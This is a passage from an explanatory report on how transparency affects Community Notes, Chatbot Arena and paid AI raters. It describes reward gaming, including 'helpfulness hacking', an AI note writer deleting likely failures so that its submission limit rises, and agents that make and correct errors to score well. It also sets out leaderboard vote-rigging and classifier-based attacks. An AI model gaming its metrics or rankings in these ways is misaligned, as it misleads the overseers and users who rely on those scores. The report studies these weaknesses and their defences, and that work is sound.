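Another group also had nine bad systems to choose from, but saw data-quality scores that let them identify the good one every time. They got about three more decisions in ten right than people who saw only names. They still used an AI system for only 58% of decisions, although the good one would almost certainly have done better than they did. This group had only 30 people because Erlei and colleagues expected nearly everyone with full information to behave the same way.

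### Feeling informed, checking and being checked

Publishing a feedback process might make users feel informed, let experts find faults, or lead the developer to take more care because outsiders could inspect it. Most of these experiments measure only how ordinary people feel, and the evidence on that is mixed. For example, students in Kizilcec's experiment who were shown more information felt they understood less.

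Experts need different material. A statistician checking whether the algorithm had treated disappointed students fairly would want the individual grades, even though showing those grades to the students cancelled the benefit of the explanation. The case for expert checking is mainly an argument about what experts could do with such material. For instance, outsiders can rerun the calculations behind Community Notes, a system that adds context to social media posts, because its code and data are public. None of the experiments above asked experts to look for faults in a feedback process. Erlei and colleagues cite studies of radiologists and endoscopists, but those test how well doctors use an AI system's advice.

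Some evidence suggests that disclosure changes the behaviour of people being scored. *From Opacity to Transparency* covers eight studies of job interviews. Candidates were more stressed, and presented themselves more deceptively, when an algorithm evaluated them than when a person did. Transparency about the algorithm brought both close to the level found with human evaluators, even though it could have helped candidates game the interview. The hiring decisions benefited less, because the AI scores did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones and human evaluators relied on the scores anyway.

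The evidence on firms comes from other industries. In theory, if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best firm will disclose. Buyers will then suspect the firms that haven't disclosed, so the next best will disclose too, and so on down to the worst. Erlei and colleagues point out that this often fails in practice, because sellers publish what makes them look good and hide the rest or make it hard to understand.

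Outside pressure can help. According to the reviewed research, prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards also changed how health care providers behaved, but partly by encouraging them to select patients according to risk, since a hospital can game its report card by avoiding very sick patients.

AI developers might respond in both ways, and rankings of company transparency depend on the better response. Restaurants are an easier case, though, because an inspector can see that a kitchen is dirty. Erlei and colleagues note that most of the evidence for disclosure comes from products that are fairly simple to regulate.

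## Community Notes: a rating system that publishes its code and data

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers add fact-checking notes to posts they consider misleading. A note is usually a sentence or two with links to sources. Other volunteers rate it "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and an algorithm uses their ratings to determine whether everyone else on X sees it. X publishes the algorithm's code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the algorithm to estimate the score of every note and the viewpoint of every rater.

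X built the system to moderate posts, but its ratings can also train language models. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how several different kinds of people would rate a draft note. The Community Notes formula would turn those predictions into a helpfulness score, which the language model would receive as its reward. Ordinary RLHF often relies on a small group of raters, whereas this reward would reflect a large public with conflicting views. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for something else, training on which scientific papers get cited.)

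Training of this general kind has since happened. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model trained further on Community Notes data. It writes for an automated system called the Community Writer, which in June 2026 produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated Helpful. The researchers all work for SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), the company behind both Grok and Community Notes. According to the paper, the training used information about what people had previously found helpful. The method could have been the one proposed in 2025 or something simpler, such as training the model to imitate notes that had done well. Anyone can study the ratings, but SpaceXAI has a large advantage in using them as a reward because X forbids outside developers to train foundation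 models on its content.

A model trained for high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes instead of accurate ones, a risk that Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on one bland style that nobody objects to, so they suggest extra reward for notes that try something new. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average. Those ratings measure approval, so only separate fact-checking could show whether the AI's notes were also more accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but X did not allow AI writers until later.

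X also publishes the rule that limits how many notes an AI writer can submit. The limit depends mainly on the writer's hit rate: the number of notes rated Helpful, minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A writer with 20 Helpful and 10 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%. If it had deleted those 10 Not Helpful notes after their first few poor ratings, they would still have counted in the total but not as failures, and its hit rate would have been 20%. The Community Writer deletes notes that seem likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, which is the reason Miller and colleagues give, but under this formula it also raises the writer's limit without improving its writing. Whether that is gaming depends on what X meant the hit rate to measure.

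### How a note earns its place

If X displayed every note with a majority of Helpful ratings, the larger political camp could decide what everyone saw. The algorithm instead rewards notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. It does this by fitting a formula to all the ratings at once, counting Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

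- μ is people's overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, about 0.17.
- i_u is the generosity of the rater, u. This also averages about 0.17.
- i_n is the helpfulness score of the note, n: the support that remains after allowing for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

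The algorithm derives the scale from patterns of agreement in past ratings, without a preset meaning. Li and Bakker report that the scale closely follows politics, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

X generally displays a note only if its helpfulness score is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the note's position must be less than 0.5 from the centre.

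The invented notes below have 70 ratings each, about the average on X. All the raters are of average generosity and sit at either −0.5 or +0.5. For simplicity, the calculation fixes the raters' values in advance, while the real algorithm estimates everything together.

| Note | Ratings from the left | Ratings from the right | Helpfulness score | Note's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 35 Helpful | 35 Helpful | 0.57 | 0 |
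| Disputed | 35 Not Helpful | 35 Helpful | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| One-sided | None | 70 Helpful | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The one-sided note has as many Helpful ratings as the agreed one and no objections, but X would not display it. For each of its raters, the formula predicts 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.28 + (0.5 × 0.69), or about 0.96, which is close to the actual rating of 1. The ratings can't show how much of that support came from the note's quality and how much from shared politics, because nobody on the left rated the note.

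A penalty on large values determines how the model divides ratings between a note's helpfulness and shared politics. In the version that Truong and colleagues describe, the penalty is five times as heavy on the helpfulness score as on the note's position. The model therefore favors shared politics, and the last term accounts for more than half of the part of the ratings attributed to the note. Even 7,000 Helpful ratings from raters with the same position would raise the helpfulness score only to 0.29.

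The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. If only ten people had rated the agreed note, five from each side, it would score about 0.32. Ten ratings can be enough if the raters are less generous than average, because praise from a harsh rater counts for more. Of the 1.85 million notes in X's data from January 2025, 7.9% had Helpful status, 4.0% had Not Helpful status, and the other 88% were waiting for more ratings.

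### Manufactured agreement

In a simple upvote system, an attacker needs only enough votes. Community Notes also requires the raters to have different viewpoints, which is harder to fake. But the algorithm infers each account's viewpoint from its past ratings, so one person with several accounts can rate notes in ways that make the accounts look like opponents. When those accounts later support the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement across the political divide.

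*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used the published data to simulate 100 invented accounts, which ended up spread from about −0.4 to 0.4 on the viewpoint scale. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings from the best-placed accounts would push each recent note over the threshold. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
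|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the cutoff for Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the cutoff for Helpful) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, assumes accounts at extreme positions that some real raters occupy but the simulated accounts did not reach. Within the range the simulated accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. No note below the Not Helpful cutoff could cross the threshold with so few ratings, so an attacker could promote a mediocre note much more easily than one that raters had firmly rejected.

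Selvam and colleagues estimate that moving one note would cost $30.50. Of this, $30 pays for ten phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number for each account. The other 50 cents pays for ten ratings, which take ten seconds each, at California's minimum wage. Predicting how the algorithm will treat a note costs almost nothing, because the code and data are free and the computing is cheap.

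The total is probably a little low for a single attack. Accounts must be at least six months old, and the estimate leaves out the cost of building up their rating histories. Each simulated account first rated 100 notes, which would add nearly $50 for ten accounts at the same wage. An attacker could spread that cost over several notes by reusing the accounts.

The analysis also showed that the formula can raise a note's score in response to a Not Helpful rating. The one-sided note above has 70 Helpful ratings from people at +0.5 and a score of 0.28. A Helpful rating from one more person, further out at +1, would raise the score to 0.29, but a Not Helpful rating from the same person would raise it to 0.33.

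This happens because the formula had attributed much of the note's support to shared politics. If that were correct, someone further to the right should like the note even more. Her dislike makes shared politics a worse explanation, so the formula attributes more of the support to the note itself. This makes some sense, since a note that people at the far end of its own side dislike may be less partisan than it looked. But nobody on the left has rated it yet, and Selvam and colleagues reasonably think that disapproval shouldn't count in a note's favour. The effect arises only when the existing raters have very similar politics and the new one is further out on the same side.

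### A repair that works in the open

To make the attack harder, Selvam and colleagues distinguished ratings that X asks for, through a notification or a feed of notes that need ratings, from ratings people give because they come across a note or go looking for it. X now calculates a second score from the ratings it asked for. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. X could instead have raised the threshold, required more ratings or checked identities more strictly, but the first two changes would delay good notes, and the third would keep out some honest volunteers.

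An attacker can still choose which note to target, but not whom X asks to rate it. If X sampled 1% of raters at random, an attacker who needed ten votes in the sample would have to control about 1,000 accounts instead of ten. The cost per note would rise a hundredfold, to about $3,000. That figure follows from the assumed 1% and doesn't measure how well the filter works on X. The attacker could reuse the 1,000 accounts against other notes, though accounts that often vote together are easier to detect.

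X deployed the repair before the paper came out and released it with the rest of the code. Publishing it does little harm because an attacker who knows exactly how the sampling works still doesn't know which accounts X will ask. The employer in the two-task model could announce her coin toss for much the same reason.

The 48-hour delay does keep some information secret. Attackers can't look up how other people are rating a new note, so they have to predict it. X makes an exception for AI writers with a good enough record, which can see the ratings on their own notes as they arrive, grouped into three ranges of viewpoint.

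The simulation tests only the core formula, but X has other defences. It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar voting patterns and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side, though this adds little protection against accounts that already pose as opponents. The simulation stops when a note crosses the threshold, whereas on X a newly displayed note attracts more raters, who may vote it down. However, a real attacker might do better than the simulated one, for instance by using accounts with a record of harsh ratings. The $30.50 is therefore a rough price for defeating the formula alone, and attacking the whole system could cost considerably more.

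Four of the paper's seven authors worked for xAI on Community Notes, and the lead author had been an intern there. They had an obvious interest in saying that X had dealt with the weakness. They also knew the defences well, and other researchers can check their analysis because it uses public code and data.

### Volunteers who vote against good notes

The same method can remove a note that X is already displaying, but there are cruder ways. In March 2025 Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its subscribers to vote against a note on one of its own X posts. The note corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and raters had found it helpful. About a day after the appeal, it lost its Helpful status. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, found at least twenty similar appeals by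 this channel and another. Making such an appeal requires no understanding of the code. The timing doesn't prove that this one worked, since notes can lose their status for other reasons.

Truong and colleagues asked how many hostile raters it would take to break the system. They ran X's published code on 20,000 simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set, which nobody can do for real notes. Under most assumptions, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished even when the raters were honest.

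The researchers then added raters who deliberately voted against helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this every time, without coordinating, the system published only unhelpful notes. X's algorithm discards raters whose votes match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time, which works while hostile raters are rare. At around 12%, they influence the verdicts so much that this filter no longer catches them.

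Raters who targeted only one side's notes could suppress all of that side's helpful notes when they made up about 20% of all raters, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarised, or tended to rate notes from one side, the attackers needed fewer people. In the worst combination, 5% of raters could block 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

Even 5% would be a far larger operation than casting ten votes on one note, since X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of them is nearly 58,000 accounts. The hostile raters in the simulation also know exactly which notes are helpful and, at the thresholds above, vote down every one they can. A real campaign would be less accurate and less diligent. It might also be visible in the data, because the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%, but only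 to someone who had worked out which notes were targeted.

### Trust, attack and defence

Twitter released the code and data in 2022, saying that "earning trust starts with transparency". People do seem to trust the notes, but perhaps for a different reason. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some of them misleading. The misleading posts carried either a note explaining the problem or a simple warning flag from experts or the community. People across the political spectrum trusted the notes more than the flags, mainly because the notes explained the problem and not because people trusted community fact-checkers more in general. The experiment didn't vary what people knew about the scoring, so it doesn't show whether publishing the algorithm adds any trust.

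Openness clearly helps an attacker prepare, and Selvam and colleagues see no way to make preparation much more expensive without reducing transparency. But $30 of the $30.50 pays for accounts, which would cost the same if X published nothing. Secrecy would make the attacker's predictions less accurate and might lead to costly near misses, like those of the loan applicants who guessed the bank's cutoff slightly wrong, but it probably wouldn't prevent the attack. Volunteers would still need to know that a note must appeal to people who usually disagree. From that, an attacker could guess that the disagreement is mostly political, then learn more by watching which notes X displayed.

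Openness has also helped the defence. Selvam and colleagues' paper is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because X's own staff helped to write it and could have run the same analysis on private data. Truong and colleagues are a better example of outside scrutiny, because they work at Indiana University and depended on the public code.

Public ratings also let anyone search past votes for signs of manufactured agreement. Such a search is useful because the code and data had been public for about four years when Selvam and colleagues published, so someone else could have found the weakness earlier and used it secretly.

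A fair test of whether secrecy affects manipulation would compare X with a similar system that keeps its code and data private. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta and TikTok use the same core algorithm as X but don't give researchers access to their data or code. Without the ratings, nobody outside the two companies can measure how much manipulation occurs on their systems. Even with that data, a difference between Meta and X might reflect size rather than secrecy, since Meta's system had about 15,000 notes in mid-2025 and X's had 1.9 million.

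## Chatbot Arena: public votes that rank AI models

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, later became a company called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. That month, LMArena (2026) reported an audience of more than 5 million people a month.

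Unlike Community Notes, which relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, Arena's formula ignores who is voting, so anyone who can cast enough votes can move a model up or down. Arena also has to deal with large companies as contestants. They supply the models, talk to the organisers and receive the visitors' questions.

### How a vote changes a rating

Arena turns votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models, but on a different scale:

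P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the leaderboard, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November 2026 with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. By the formula, voters should prefer Carbon to Argon 51% of the time. Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488, should beat Carbon in 44% of their battles. Ratings at the top are so close that a change of a few points can move a model several places.

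Arena at first updated its ratings after every battle, using the Elo method familiar from chess:

new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k scales the rating change. Suppose k is 4 and a model rated 1500 meets one rated 1400. The formula gives the stronger model a 64% chance of winning. If it wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64), or about 1.4 points, and its opponent loses the same amount. If the weaker model wins, it gains about 2.6 points and the stronger model loses the same amount, because that result was less likely.

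Arena now calculates ratings from all the votes at once, so each vote matters less as votes accumulate. For a model that has won half of its battles against equally strong opponents, and with the opponents' ratings held fixed, one more win adds about 0.35 points at 1,000 votes but only 0.004 points at 84,188 votes, the number Claude Opus 4.6 had in November. On the same simplified assumptions, Argon, with 27,193 votes, would need about 560 extra wins to catch Carbon. Carbon had only 4,262 votes, so about 90 extra losses would bring it down to Argon's level. New models' ratings are therefore easier to move. Arena publishes a margin of error with each rating, and Carbon's was 10 points either way.

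### What Arena publishes and what developers receive

Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, links to the ranking code and promises to release "a fraction" of the data. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods. The policy concludes that anyone can audit the leaderboard. Someone with the code and a sample of votes can check that the formula works as described and that the scores look plausible, but they cannot recompute the current ranking, as they could with Community Notes, or find out whether Arena left out votes it should have counted.

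Visitors type personal things into chatbots, which is a good reason to withhold their conversations. That reason applies much less to the votes. Most of the public records that researchers have used show only which two models were compared and which one won.

Developers get much more data from Arena than the public does. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question visitors ask that model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with models hosted by a third party, whose makers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles. Arena also gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models, to help them improve those models. Data from the leaderboard therefore feeds back into training, even though Arena doesn't train the models itself.

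The company's income comes from the same developers. LMArena named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms that use its evaluations, and said that by December 2025 customers were spending on its paid service at a rate of more than $30 million a year. In an earlier announcement, LMArena called neutrality essential to its success as a business. That is probably true, since few customers would pay for a ranking that nobody trusted, but LMArena still has to remain neutral between its own customers.

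### Voters who recognise the models

Arena hides the models' names so that people judge the answers and not the brands. This also stops people from voting for a favourite model unless they can recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that recognising a model is fairly easy. They collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple classifier to identify a given model by its wording. With well-chosen questions, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most of the models.

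That figure slightly overstates how well the attack would work on Arena. Half of the answers in the test came from the target model, but on Arena that model would appear in only one battle out of every 60 or 70. If the classifier raised a false alarm in 5% of the other battles, it would produce about three false detections for every correct one. However, the mistaken votes would be spread over many other models, so most would add noise without helping any one rival.

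Huang and colleagues then replayed Arena's past votes and added an attacker who voted only when the classifier recognised the chosen model. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Raising a model in 129th place by four places took only 381 votes, partly because it had fewer votes already.

Casting the votes is the smaller part of the work. To meet the fifth-placed model often enough, the attacker would have to start about 206,000 battles and leave most of them without voting. Arena can make each of those battles more expensive, so Huang and colleagues break the price of an attack into three parts:

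cost = (accounts × price per account) + (battles × price per battle) + cost of the classifier

If Arena had no defences, an attacker could use a single account and pay little more than the $440 it cost to build the classifier. But Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, and it threw out votes when an answer revealed the model's name. After Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024, they worked with Arena's staff on further defences, including logins and tests to check that visitors are human.

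Arena could also reject questions that someone had asked before. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attacker would then pay about $2.20 per battle to prepare a new question and a classifier for it. Over 206,000 battles, that comes to roughly $450,000. The estimate assumes that a classifier trained on one question is useless for the next, which later work suggests is too optimistic. It also doesn't cover developers promoting their own models, who can recognise those models' answers far more easily than outsiders can.

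They also propose that Arena publish a slightly false leaderboard. An attacker who votes at random in battles that don't involve the target model looks different from ordinary voters, who tend to prefer the stronger model. A more careful attacker can avoid detection by following the public ranking in those battles. If Arena added random errors to the ratings it published, the attacker's votes would follow those errors and become detectable. But everyone else would see the false ratings too, and larger errors would catch more attackers but mislead more readers. This seems a serious drawback, since a leaderboard exists to publish accurate ratings.

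Huang and colleagues ran all their attacks on a simulated copy of the leaderboard. When they published their paper, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard in this way.

### Using every battle

An attacker who waits for one model to appear wastes nearly all of their effort, because the site has more than 190 models and a given model takes part in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also use votes in the other 99% to improve that model's ranking.

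This works because the formula fits all the ratings together. If a rival ranks just above the attacker's model, the attacker can lower the rival's rating by voting against it whenever it meets a third model. Even a battle that involves neither the rival nor the attacker's model can help. If one of the two models in it has lost to the attacker's model, a vote for that model raises its rating, so the attacker's earlier win over it counts for more.

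Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. In one demonstration, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places, compared with one place when about 27,000 ordinary votes were added instead. Across several models, 20,000 votes raised a model by an average of about ten places when the attacker voted in every battle, and about four when the attacker acted only in battles that included the model. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their 20,000 should be compared with the 206,000 battles in the earlier study, not its 3,127 votes. Most of the gains were in the lower half of the table, where models are easier to move.

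In those tests the attacker always knew which models were answering. A harder test used 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, and compared attackers with different information. An attacker with the full record of past votes raised the target model about five places on average. One with only the public ratings raised it about three, and one who voted only in the target model's battles raised it about two, even with perfect recognition. These averages cover only four models, but they suggest that withholding the raw votes would reduce the gain while leaving more than half of it to an attacker who can see the leaderboard.

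The classifier in this study also worked on questions that weren't in its training data, picking the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time, so an attacker probably wouldn't need to pay for a new classifier for every new question.

None of the defences Min and colleagues tested removed the gain entirely. One discarded any vote that was too surprising given the current ratings. At its strictest setting, it cut the average rise from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also have discarded every honest vote for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Another flagged people whose votes didn't resemble those of ordinary users, but an attacker who voted normally in about a fifth of battles reduced the detection rate to 20% and kept most of the gain.

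Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter of this second kind in September 2025. The filter removes votes by people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", and the entry sensibly does not specify the patterns.

### Many private tests, one public score

AI developers can improve their ranking without fake votes if they can choose which of their results the public sees. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and Arena's users began asking about the version on the leaderboard. It was an experimental variant that Meta had customised to please human judges, not the model it had released to the public. In a statement reproduced on Willison's weblog (2025), LMArena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read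 the answers, promised to tighten its rules, and added the public version to the site. That version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

Later that month Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested at least 27 model variants on Arena in March 2025, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. A developer could see how each variant scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period, which suggests that some developers didn't know the option existed.

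Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the variants are identical, because each score is partly luck. A rating based on 1,000 votes typically differs from the true value by about 11 points. If a developer submits ten copies of the same model, the best will score about 17 points too high on average. With 27 copies, the figure is about 22 points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place in November 2026.

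Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, and choosing the higher score is therefore misleading. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

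The paper's simulation produced bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The Decoder repeated the larger figure. With 1,000 votes per variant, luck alone would not produce either gain, so the simulated models must also have differed in quality. The part of the gain that comes from quality needn't be gaming. A developer that tries ten different models and releases the most popular one has found a more popular model, provided that the public gets the same one, which did not happen with Llama 4.

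The hidden names and the private tests are both forms of secrecy, but they have very different effects. Arena hides every model's name from voters until they vote, and the method works even though everyone knows about it. The private tests mainly helped the companies that ran many of them, and the unused scores stayed hidden permanently. Those companies also benefited more while few people knew about the arrangement. If Arena had announced that one company was choosing between 27 scores, rival companies would have asked to do the same and readers would have trusted the ranking less.

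Arena's openness helped outsiders discover only some of this. Singh and colleagues used public vote records and old versions of the leaderboard to estimate how much data each company received and to find models that Arena had quietly retired. The private tests did not appear in those sources. The researchers heard about them in conversation with the organisers, then counted them by collecting about 5,800 battles from the live site.

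Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear there unusually rarely. The Decoder reported that LMArena disputed their claims.

### Who gets the questions

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from Arena's battles and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company. Private tests widen the gap because each variant collects its own questions.

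To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers gave three copies of a small model the same amount of training and varied only the share of the material that came from Arena. They tested the copies on 500 difficult questions from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The table shows each copy's win rate against a Meta model of similar size and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

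| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena questions | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" improvement in the paper's summary. The test resembles Arena but is scored by an AI judge, so the gain doesn't translate directly into leaderboard points. The models were also small and had little tuning. A large developer might gain less, because it has other sources of users' questions, or more, because it can make better use of them.

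Singh and colleagues read the flat exam scores as a sign that the model had learned to do well on Arena without improving generally. The scores don't establish this, because Arena's questions come from real people, and a model that answers them better may be more useful even if it knows no more facts. Repeated questions are a better reason for suspicion. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with one month's questions has already seen some of the next month's.

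### What has changed since

Singh and colleagues asked Arena for five changes and called all of them urgent. By late 2026, Arena had clearly made one and partly made others.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena sends private results to the developer, which may also withdraw a model during the test |
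| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles where more votes would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

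The policy deals more firmly with the problem that arose with Llama 4. A developer that wants an early score must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the released model differs. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or block publication of the score.

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. This works well against luck, because the luck in the early score doesn't carry over to the new votes. If testing 27 identical copies gave a developer a 22-point advantage from 1,000 votes, adding 3,000 new votes on the chosen copy would shrink that advantage to between 5 and 6 points. But the new votes don't address the questions the developer collected through the other 26 copies.

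Unreleased models may still appear in up to 80% of battles, since the policy guarantees only that at least 20% will involve public models alone. Arena says that it reweights the votes so that its choice of models for battles doesn't bias the scores. If the method works, it answers the complaint that frequent appearances distort the ranking, but the companies whose models appear most would still receive the most data. The rules have also become a little vaguer about how often models appear. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentioned extra battles for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the later version leaves this out.

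Arena has been more forthcoming about its formulas. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new source, ordinary conversations that it had turned into battles partway through. Arena reported in its changelog that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model did better if the same company had made the model already in the conversation. It added a term to the formula to correct for each bias. Publishing these corrections does little harm, because a developer can't choose which side of the screen its answer appears on.

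In June 2026 Arena started a separate leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out longer tasks. It relies less on votes and more on what happens during the work. One of its measures, steerability, recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out. Arena said in September that this gave careless agents more chances to score and gave no credit to agents that got things right the first time. It changed the measure to count every turn it could judge in a conversation. Under the old definition, a developer could have raised an agent's score by training it to make small mistakes and then correct them when told.

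## Paid raters: open instructions and hidden checks

A company that pays people to rate a chatbot's answers has to tell them what to look for, so it can't keep its instructions very secret. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cites an internal document showing that OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Some raters write the criteria themselves. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya, who joined a project run by the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made those answers ideal.

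Checks on the raters' work need more secrecy. A rater who knows which answers the company will check can answer those carefully and guess on the rest.

### Catching a rater who guesses

A common check uses questions with known answers. The company picks comparisons on which its experts agree and mixes them into the ordinary work, formatted to look like the rest. It then removes raters who get too many of them wrong, and may throw out the rest of their work.

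Suppose 5% of items are hidden checks and a rater clicks at random between two answers. In a batch of 100 items with five checks, the chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32, so the rater fails at least one about 97% of the time. (If every item has a separate 5% chance of being a check, some batches contain fewer than five, and the figure drops to 92%.)

But careful people make mistakes too. The table compares the guesser with a rater who gets 95% of checks right.

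| Rule for removing a rater | Chance of removing the guesser | Chance of removing the careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake in 5 checks (100 items) | 97% | 23% |
| Two mistakes in 5 checks (100 items) | 81% | 2% |
| Six mistakes in 25 checks (500 items) | 99.8% | 0.1% |

If all the check items leak, the guesser answers them correctly and clicks at random on everything else. In a batch of 100 items, about 47 of the other 95 answers will be wrong, but the company records a perfect score. A partial leak is almost as bad. If raters have shared 80% of the check items, the guesser fails only one check in ten, and the chance of removal under the last rule falls from 99.8% to about 3%.

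Disclosing that 5% of items are checks gives away much less, because raters still don't know which ones. Disclosing the threshold for removal is riskier. A rater who knows that the company tolerates five mistakes in 25 checks could guess on a fifth of all items, work properly on the others, and face only about a 13% risk of removal.

Check items need clear answers, so they test attention better than judgment. To test judgment, a company can give the same comparison to several people and look for raters who often disagree with the rest. A rater who guesses will agree with anyone about half the time, but careful raters may agree only 63% of the time, the lowest rate that Casper and colleagues cite. Telling them apart reliably would take a few hundred shared items, and the company has to pay for at least two ratings of each. Raters who know that disagreement counts against them may also choose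 the answer they expect others to choose, which hides differences of opinion that the company might want to know about.

Companies also check how fast people work, and pay some contractors to review others' work. A rater who learns the minimum time can leave the page open for longer.

### Raters who use chatbots

None of the checks above reliably catches someone who pastes the work into a chatbot, because the chatbot will probably get the clear-cut questions right and agree with other raters fairly often. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three said using AI was common. Mercor, which employed two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

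Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, and suspiciously quick work. A leaked document forbids them to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even to check grammar. They also may not tell raters what made them suspicious, because that would help raters hide the signs.

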